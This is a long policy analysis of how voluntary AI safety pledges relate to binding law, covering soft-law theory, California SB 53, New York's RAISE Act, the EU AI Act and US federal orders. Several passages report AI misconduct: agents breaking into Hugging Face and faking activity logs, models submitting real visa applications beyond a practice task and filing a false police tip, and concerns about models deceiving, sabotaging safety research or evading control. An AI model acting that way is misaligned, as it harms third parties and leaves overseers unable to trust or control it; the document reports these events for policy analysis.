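Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that governments often have good reasons to choose soft law. It is easier to agree on than a binding treaty, and it leaves room to change course when nobody knows how a problem will develop. They also helped to devise a way of describing how soft a text is. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, use three dimensions:

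- Obligation is the extent to which a text legally binds the parties. An unconditional treaty duty ranks highest, and a text that expressly denies any legal effect ranks lowest.
- Precision is how clearly the text defines what the parties must do. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is more precise than a ban on reckless driving.
- Delegation is the extent to which the parties have given a third party, such as a court, the power to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes.

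A text can rank high on one dimension and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of promises between Cold War rivals on security and human rights, was explicitly non-binding but still moderately precise.

The three dimensions were meant mainly for agreements between states, so applying them to companies' promises takes some judgement. The scores below are one reasonable reading.

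| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Low: voluntary, and due to lapse once regulation arrives | Low to moderate: outsiders can check whether a company tested a model, but not whether it "prioritized" research | None: nobody monitors the companies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Low: voluntary, despite firmer verbs | Moderate: a deadline for safety frameworks, but each company sets its own risk thresholds | None: each company reports on itself |
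| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Low: "morally binding", in Trump's words | Moderate since December: dates for hiring an auditor, but no definition of "robust" controls | Low: an auditor and a board committee check each company in private |

The degree of legal obligation has hardly changed in three years, and the Joint Commitment goes only slightly further on delegation. Its auditors report to the company that hired them, and Abbott and colleagues rank such confidential monitoring below monitoring with public findings. The board committee that receives the auditors' findings is hardly a third party either.

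Imprecise wording is a bigger problem when no court or agency has the authority to interpret it. American antitrust law has banned conspiracies "in restraint of trade" since 1890, and the phrase works because courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. Without such a body, the parties usually interpret vague rules for themselves, so each signatory will decide what "robust internal controls" means, at least until someone else gets the authority to do so.

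A low score does not mean that companies will break the pledge, because Abbott and colleagues separate legalization from compliance and from how demanding the rules are. In their example, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour might slow down more for a sign saying "drive slowly" than for a 55-mile limit. Similarly, a company could meet a precise deadline for hiring an auditor and then give the auditor little to examine.

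### How soft law hardens

The most direct route is for legislators to copy a voluntary text. The UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights was largely aspirational when it was adopted in 1948. In 1966, the UN adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that turned many of the declaration's principles into more detailed legal duties. Copying can be much quicker. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* lists the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a prominent example of soft law. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act, passed the following year, has a very similar one.

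A pledge can also make a later law harder to oppose. Abbott and colleagues suggest that soft commitments may weaken objections to what follows, because the parties are supposed to act in good faith. A company that has promised to hire an outside auditor can still complain about the cost of a law requiring one, but it will struggle to argue that the audits are impossible. Some AI statutes passed since 2023 overlap with the pledges, though this doesn't prove that anyone copied them.

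Regulators and courts can use a voluntary text as a benchmark without turning it into a statute. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, publishes food standards that countries are free to ignore. Since 1995, however, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules have required countries with food-safety measures stricter than international standards to justify the difference scientifically. In July 1995, Codex members voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, for standards that allowed residues of growth hormones in beef. The European Union banned such beef, so it had to justify its stricter rule, and in 1998 it lost a WTO case because it had not backed the ban with an adequate risk assessment.

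Standards bodies can define what a pledge leaves vague. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American organisation, writes an electrical code that has no legal force of its own. States and cities then adopt it as law. An AI standards body could likewise define who counts as an "independent external auditor" and what an audit must cover, and a legislature could then refer to that standard instead of writing its own. The Joint Commitment's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so they may write the first draft of such a rule themselves.

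Finally, a buyer can put voluntary standards into a contract. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples are internal documents, but they bind a borrower once the Bank includes them in a loan agreement. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) argues that soft-law standards can promote responsible purchasing of AI in the same way. A hospital or a government department could require its supplier to follow the Seoul commitments, and could sue for breach of contract if the supplier did not. The contract would protect only the buyer, and a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause.

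### Cybersecurity rules that became mandatory

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes a case in which several of these routes worked together. In 2013 President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a cybersecurity framework, and NIST published it the next year as voluntary guidance. Congress then confirmed NIST's role but kept the framework voluntary.

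In 2016, officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five main functions. No new law or order required this, and the agencies already had staff responsible for the audits. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to use the framework and to report within 90 days on how they were doing so. An agency that did badly risked having the White House budget office flag or cut its request for technology funding.

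The framework then spread to private companies, partly through government contracts. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states also gave businesses a legal defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes followed recognised standards such as the framework. But it has become mandatory for only some of its intended users, and most private operators of critical infrastructure still have no general duty to follow it.

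Liu treats the case as proof that soft law can harden. The case is good evidence of that, but it doesn't show that the framework reduced the number of successful attacks. The framework hardened because the president could give orders to federal agencies and set terms for contractors. The comparison with AI is limited because he cannot simply order Anthropic or Meta to hire an auditor. Liu answers that the federal government buys a lot of AI and could use its contracts as leverage. That should work better on developers that want government customers than on those that can afford to turn the business down.

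Voluntary principles on consumer privacy, by contrast, did not become law. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles, to be followed by voluntary codes of conduct, and promised to work with Congress to make the principles law. Its 2015 draft bill would have let the FTC enforce them. Industry thought the draft would hold back innovation, while privacy groups complained that it had too many loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress formally introduced it. Liu argues that the government had no leverage because it was not Facebook's customer. The episode does not show that the voluntary principles blocked a law, since nobody has established that Congress would have passed one without them.

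### When soft law competes with hard law

In the cybersecurity case, soft law prepared the ground for hard law. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack think scholars have paid too much attention to this kind of cooperation. In *Hard v. Soft Law* (2010), they argue that existing research treated the two almost exclusively as alternatives or complements, when they can also be "antagonists". In *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2010), they explain that states or other groups can deliberately create new soft law to undermine binding rules they dislike.

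Shaffer and Pollack (2011) give an example in their later work on international security. The UN Charter, a binding treaty, generally prohibits the use of force between states. Governments and campaigners have argued for exceptions by citing non-binding statements on the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other countries should step in when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities. Shaffer and Pollack conclude that this obscured the law instead of clarifying it. Someone who thinks the old rule was too strict might accept that loss of clarity, but it does not fit the other account, which predicts steady progress from soft law to hard law.

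The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI that the Joint Commitment could undermine, but it does have state laws. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules. Opponents of the state laws could argue that a national accord makes them unnecessary. This would be close to the strategy Shaffer and Pollack describe, although the accord contains no claim to replace state law.

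Critics of voluntary pledges worry more that pledges will keep laws from being written. A pledge can make a problem look solved, so legislators move on and campaigners lose public attention. Levine's account of online privacy fits this worry, since the FTC stopped asking Congress for a law while companies promised to regulate themselves. Duball calls the Joint Commitment a "stopgap", and a stopgap can last for years if replacing it doesn't seem urgent.

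In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain open. On this view, a good voluntary system may be the best outcome rather than a step towards legislation.

Nonnecke defended the 2023 pledges on narrower, First Amendment grounds. Maryland had passed a law requiring websites to publish information about the political advertisements they carried. Newspapers challenged it in *Washington Post v. McManus*, and the courts blocked its enforcement against them because it compelled them to speak. Nonnecke argued that a law forcing AI companies to open their data and models to the public could meet the same objection, whereas companies can share them voluntarily. If she is right, the transparency promises may be among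 the hardest parts of a pledge to turn into American law. A duty to test a model would probably be less open to a First Amendment challenge, since it regulates what a company does more than what it publishes.

### Video-game ratings that replaced a law

*Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives video-game ratings as an example of soft law that an industry created to avoid government regulation. In December 1993 US senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, and in early 1994 some of them introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission. That September the industry launched the Entertainment Software Rating Board. Congress never passed the bill.

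At first, shops did little to enforce the ratings. In 2000, the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for people aged 17 and over, and 85% succeeded. By 2012, the figure had fallen to 13%.

The ratings also helped defeat a later law. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors in 2005, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court ruled mainly on free speech grounds, but the majority also noted that the voluntary system already did much to keep such games from children, which left the state with less of a problem to solve.

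The ratings helped displace legislation twice, and by the FTC's measure they eventually worked fairly well. But the system had advantages that the AI pledges lack. A parent can see the rating on the box, and a government agency checked the shops and published the results. The board can also fine publishers that hide content from it, so the ratings system was never a pledge without sanctions. An AI accord could displace a law without working as well as the ratings did.

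### How to tell a stepping stone from a substitute

A pledge without sanctions may be a stepping stone that makes a later law more likely or better, or a substitute that makes one less likely or weaker.

| Evidence | Stepping stone | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Bills on the same subject | More bills advance after the pledge | Bills that had real support stall after it |
| Legislators' stated reasons | They cite the pledge as a model | They cite it as a reason not to legislate |
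| Signatories' lobbying | They accept laws that match their promises | They oppose laws that match their promises |
| Wording of new laws | It keeps or tightens the pledge's terms | It is weaker than drafts that existed before the pledge |

The fact that laws followed pledges does little by itself to show that the pledges shaped them. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) finds that the spread of generative AI moved the focus of AI governance from soft law to hard law. This shift is evidence against the claim that soft law always prevents legislation. But ChatGPT and public alarm could have prompted both the pledges and the laws, in which case neither caused the other.

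Comparing similar legislatures with and without a pledge can mislead, because pledges aren't assigned at random. A government may seek a pledge because it cannot pass a law, and the pledge would then look like the cause of a failure that came first. Records from inside the legislative process could help more. If a senator's staff had drafted an audit bill in August 2026 and dropped it in October, citing the accord in emails, that would be strong evidence that the accord had taken the place of a law.

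So far there is little evidence on the Joint Commitment. Federal AI bills had stalled before anyone signed it. The AI Civil Rights Act, which would require reviews before companies deploy AI in areas such as employment and housing, was first introduced in 2024 and had not received a floor vote when Liu wrote about it in September 2026. The Joint Commitment cannot have caused that delay, though it could prolong it. Rugaber and colleagues report that its text leaves codification open, which is at least compatible with its being a step toward legislation.

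Liu sees a more hopeful sign in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. It asks developers to submit unreleased frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access, but it forbids mandatory licensing. Policy groups immediately called on Congress to make the review compulsory, and Liu infers from this that the order should be only a first stage. Their response shows that some people want a law, but the Obama administration also wanted a privacy law, and Congress did not pass one. The stepping-stone account won't gain much support unless Congress acts this time.

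The same pledge could also have opposite effects in different legislatures. Members of Congress might cite the accord as a reason to wait, while legislators in California or New York borrow its audit requirement. Researchers would then conclude that the pledge replaced legislation if they studied only Congress, or that it led to legislation if they studied only the states.

### What surveys of AI soft law found

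The largest survey of AI soft law predates all the government-brokered pledges. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Gary Marchant and colleagues at Arizona State University found 634 programmes published between 2001 and the end of 2019. Governments created 36% of them, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

Only about 30% of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The count included modest internal measures, such as staff training, a budget or a committee, as well as external ones, such as third-party verification, so the share with an independent check was probably well below 30%. Recommendations, strategies and statements of principle made up 79% of the total, while certification and similar voluntary schemes made up less than 3%.

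All three AI pledges would score better on this measure than most of the programmes in the survey, because each includes at least one mechanism, such as public reporting or the Joint Commitment's board committees. Marchant, in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had already listed board-level oversight systems as a form of soft law, and called such measures inherently imperfect because nobody can directly enforce them. A programme that has a mechanism can still leave the company in charge of it.

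The survey's age seriously limits it, because it cannot show whether programmes became more credible after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Later work mostly addresses other questions. Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, examines enforcement and reports that soft law's most cited weakness is that it works only when companies think compliance serves their interests. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classifies regulation rather than repeating the count. No comparable survey appears to cover the pledges made since 2023.

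Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) propose "Soft Law 2.0", which builds incentives and mechanisms into a programme from the start. The threat of less flexible regulation is one incentive, as it was for the video game industry. Another is to make compliance a condition of something organisations want, such as insurance, grant funding or publication in a leading journal. Independent certification, rankings and labels can also put a company's reputation at stake.

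An insurer could apply this to the Joint Commitment without waiting for Congress. It might charge an AI developer $10 million a year for liability cover, but only $7 million if an accredited auditor has examined its controls. The developer could put the $3 million it saves each year toward the audit, and the insurer would have its own reasons to reject a superficial one. The scheme works only if insurers can estimate the risk, which is difficult for rare disasters.

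Marchant has since proposed a legal incentive as well. An article listed in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology's *Gary E. Marchant — Articles* recommends that states use private standards as "liability shields", which protect companies that follow them from some lawsuits. Some states already do something similar to reward good cybersecurity. A shield would give developers a strong reason to meet an audit standard, but it would also take legal claims away from people injured by an audited model, so much would depend on who wrote the standard and how demanding it was.

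## Which parts of the AI pledges have become legal duties?

The promise companies made at Seoul to publish a safety framework has become law in more places than any other pledge. California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union reaches a similar result through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. Legislators have been less willing to require outside audits. The United States has no general federal law on any of these subjects.

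The table compares the pledges with the law on five subjects. The match is loosest for incident reports, because the closest pledges were only to work towards sharing information about risks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required of large developers | Required of large developers | Code signatories give one to regulators and publish a summary where needed | Not required |
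| Follow the framework | Required; up to $1 million per violation | Required; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Code signatories commit to it | Not required |
| Test before release | No set tests; developers must summarise their own risk assessments | Largely follows California | Required for the most powerful models | Not required; a 2023 order made developers report test results |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | No general duty |
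| Outside audit | Not required; developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | Not required | Code signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not required |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended a "trust but verify" ethos in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under SB 53, as Ziosi explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get some power to check the companies' claims.

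The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A start-up that trained such a model and had $80 million in revenue would have to publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, but would not need a framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the start-up would not owe a penalty under the law if it violated these duties.

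These thresholds may soon become outdated. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but the final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California’s SB 53*.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework duty therefore does not cover a chatbot that encourages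 one teenager's suicide.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks from a company's internal use of its own models. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) points out that the bill prescribes no standards, and that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Each company therefore still sets its own thresholds, which was the main weakness of the Seoul text.

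A company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so it could apparently loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. The Seoul text also allowed changes if the company explained them publicly, but it set no deadline.

SB 53 is stricter about what a company must publish at release. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a full account of its safety tests, the dispute was over what it had promised in Seoul. If Google released a similar model today that met the computing threshold, it would break California law by omitting the summaries.

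### False statements and penalties

The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The state does not have to link the statement to a sale or a consumer. If a developer made a false claim about its safeguards at the White House, arguing that it was speaking to the president might therefore work under ordinary consumer-protection law but would help little under this one.

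A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who honestly but wrongly announced that her company had finished its biological-weapons tests would be covered only if she had some basis for believing it, such as a report from the testing team.

The exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a safeguard has still broken the law. A company that sincerely makes a promise and later breaks it could violate this duty without violating the ban, if the promise is in its framework.

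Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty under SB 53, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so the total could be much higher if a court counted each day or each unprotected model as a separate violation. Private plaintiffs who lost money because of a violation might try to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to leave enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General.

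California's Attorney General may struggle to discover violations of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General. The legislature removed protection for contractors from the bill, although developers often use outsiders to test their models.

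An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the state better evidence of whether large developers follow their own protocols. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had substantially followed those protocols. The auditor would then have sent a summary to the Attorney General. The Assembly committee reports that legislators dropped this duty to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Anthropic supported the bill, while several business groups opposed it or wanted amendments.

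### An incident that California did not count

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report one (California Governor's Office, 2025). But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an official from the office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

This follows from the definition, which has four categories. Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so the state could have argued that the fourth category applied. OpenAI could have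 replied that trying to steal test answers does not demonstrate a greater risk of 50 deaths.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI's leaders have since called for strengthening the law. Even with a lower threshold, the state laws would still not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the company must keep, a gap that LaRoche describes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026).

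### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation that a company had breached the duty to follow its framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

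OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

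The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and thought the wording "doesn't look ambiguous".

A court would first have to decide what the framework required. If it required safeguards for every model with a high cyber rating, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading would not excuse it from complying, though that belief could help against a claim that the company had misled people about its compliance. If it required safeguards only for models that also had autonomy, the dispute would be about whether OpenAI's tests were good enough to rule autonomy out, and SB 53 sets no standard for that.

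No court has ruled on the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any action over this release. California's November suit against OpenAI arose from the Hugging Face attack, not from this release.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became much more like California's law after the legislature first passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

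According to Davis Polk, large developers must implement, publish and follow a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's Attorney General can seek these penalties.

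New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could matter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, not 15 days, but the definition of an incident is essentially the same, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face might still not count. New York has also given rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could make vague duties more precise without another bill, depending on how far its powers reach.

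Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour deadline, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, whether or not they have signed any commitments. Its heaviest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act therefore requires testing directly, while California mainly requires a company to carry out and summarise the assessments in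 its own framework.

The Act describes these duties broadly and relies on a code of practice to explain how companies can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it and send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified ones. The public may see only summaries of the framework and reports.

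Signing is voluntary, and not every leading developer has signed. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, at least until the EU adopts formal technical standards. A developer that has not signed must show that it has another adequate way to comply. For example, if the AI Office asks how developers tested whether their models could help with cyberattacks, a signatory can show that it carried out the steps in the code, while a developer that hasn't signed has to explain its own method and persuade officials that it is good enough.

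The Commission can still find that a company that signed the code broke the Act, though breaching the code is not an offence in itself. But the Act requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine, so a company that signed and kept its commitments can cite this in its favour.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and order companies to withdraw them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation in California. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

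An early test involves the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). They add that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack, because the Act's definition of a serious incident requires consequences such as death, disrupted critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Commission guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it does not bind courts.

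The code is more specific than the Act here, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. OpenAI signed the code, so it would find it awkward to argue that such breaches fall outside the reporting system, even if a court eventually read the Act more narrowly. The European rules do not require an independent outside inquiry into an incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

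### Federal orders and bills

The first American attempt to turn the pledges into legal duties was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, three months after the White House first announced the pledges. The order relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming results. The order did not set a general requirement to pass a safety test before release.

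These duties lasted less than 15 months because they rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order requiring agencies to review the actions they had taken under Biden's order and rescind them where necessary, as DiResta notes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026).

The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI in the absence of federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order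 can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree with it. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard.

Congress has not supplied that standard. Senate opponents blocked an AI safety-review bill on 29 September 2026, the same day that six companies signed the Joint Commitment. Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $2 million, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої*, 2026). It would cover attempts by AI systems to evade control or resist being shut down, as well as completed harm. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and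 Scarcella, 2026) describes a further Senate proposal that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions under a "duty of care".

### Did the White House make incident reports compulsory?

In October 2026 the administration announced what sounded like a new legal duty. Anthropic had told the government that during testing one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but it found the live one when the practice form failed to load. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

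The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called the process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". Their statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, cites no statute or regulation and sets out no consequences for companies that fail to disclose incidents.

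The closest thing to a legal basis in the Force's statement is its mention of a "memorandum of understanding with America's frontier SI labs", apparently the Joint Commitment. But the Joint Commitment is probably not a contract, and its four layers of controls and audits do not include a promise to notify the government of incidents. The demand also applied to all AI companies, but only six had signed the Joint Commitment. Since Congress has given the Force no power to make rules, its statement did not create an enforceable duty.

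Some incidents do trigger older laws. Merken and Scarcella explain that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. Neither rule fits the visa applications well, because Anthropic had not yet listed its shares and no data breach was reported. Agencies can also compel answers in particular cases. The FTC, whose chair helps lead the Force, can issue a civil investigative demand, and a company that knowingly lies to federal officials about something material may be committing a crime. These powers don't oblige every developer to volunteer information before an agency asks for it.

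The steps that followed looked more like a voluntary system. Stan reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting and left Emil Michael to design a way for companies to report incidents. The next day, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the practices cover any significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises an operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected, and that they also cover near misses. The visa applications would probably qualify, although they would be far below the threshold in California's definition, which is compulsory but currently narrower.

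By mid-November the Force had reportedly moved from threats to incentives. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software vendor's news page, says the Force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents. If that account is right, the administration was by then offering an incentive for reporting that it had called compulsory five weeks earlier.

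### Which laws actually drew on the pledges?

The clearest but shortest-lived link between the pledges and legal duties is the Biden administration's 2023 executive order. When the administration announced the order, it said that the order built on earlier work, including the voluntary commitments from 15 companies. The administration had negotiated those commitments itself and promised an order alongside them, so there is little doubt that the commitments led to the order.

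The evidence for SB 53 is good but less specific. In the press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, says that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test for safety and establish safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The press release does not name Seoul or the White House, though the description fits both. The law's findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough.

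Those findings could just as easily refer to the companies' own practices as to a pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit called for them. The summit spread the practice to more companies and set a deadline, which probably made it easier to call the practice an industry norm. But California might have written much the same law without the summit.

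MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that amendments replaced much of the New York bill's original text with language from California's SB 53. Any influence the pledges had on SB 53 therefore reached New York through California rather than directly from a summit.

EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul commitments were announced, so the commitments cannot have shaped the Act's duties on testing and incidents. The EU's code of practice came later, and the Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw one up. The frameworks in the code closely resemble those promised at Seoul, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the drafters took them from there.

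Outside audits appeared in proposed legislation before they appeared in a pledge. California legislators proposed compulsory outside audits in SB 1047 in 2024 and again in an early version of SB 53, but neither requirement became law. The Joint Commitment included a weaker form of outside audit in September 2026, with findings sent to a company's own board instead of the Attorney General.

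## How does the risk of enforcement change what companies will sign?

A bigger penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge gives signatories more reason to keep it, but it also gives every company more reason not to sign. Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1990s, when governments were negotiating voluntary pollution agreements with industry.

### The price of a signature

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, consider a regulator that asks a polluter to cut its emissions voluntarily. If the polluter refuses, the legislature may pass a law requiring the cuts. Suppose the law would cost the polluter $80 million and has a 25% chance of passing. Refusing then costs $20 million on average, so the polluter will accept any agreement that costs less.

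A company will therefore promise less when the law is less likely to pass. If the law had only a 5% chance of passing, the company would agree to spend no more than $4 million. The regulator might accept that because the law it would prefer probably won't pass, and the environment could end up better or worse off as a result. Voluntary agreements have one clear advantage, which *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) describes as flexibility. A company that chooses its own methods can often meet a target more cheaply.

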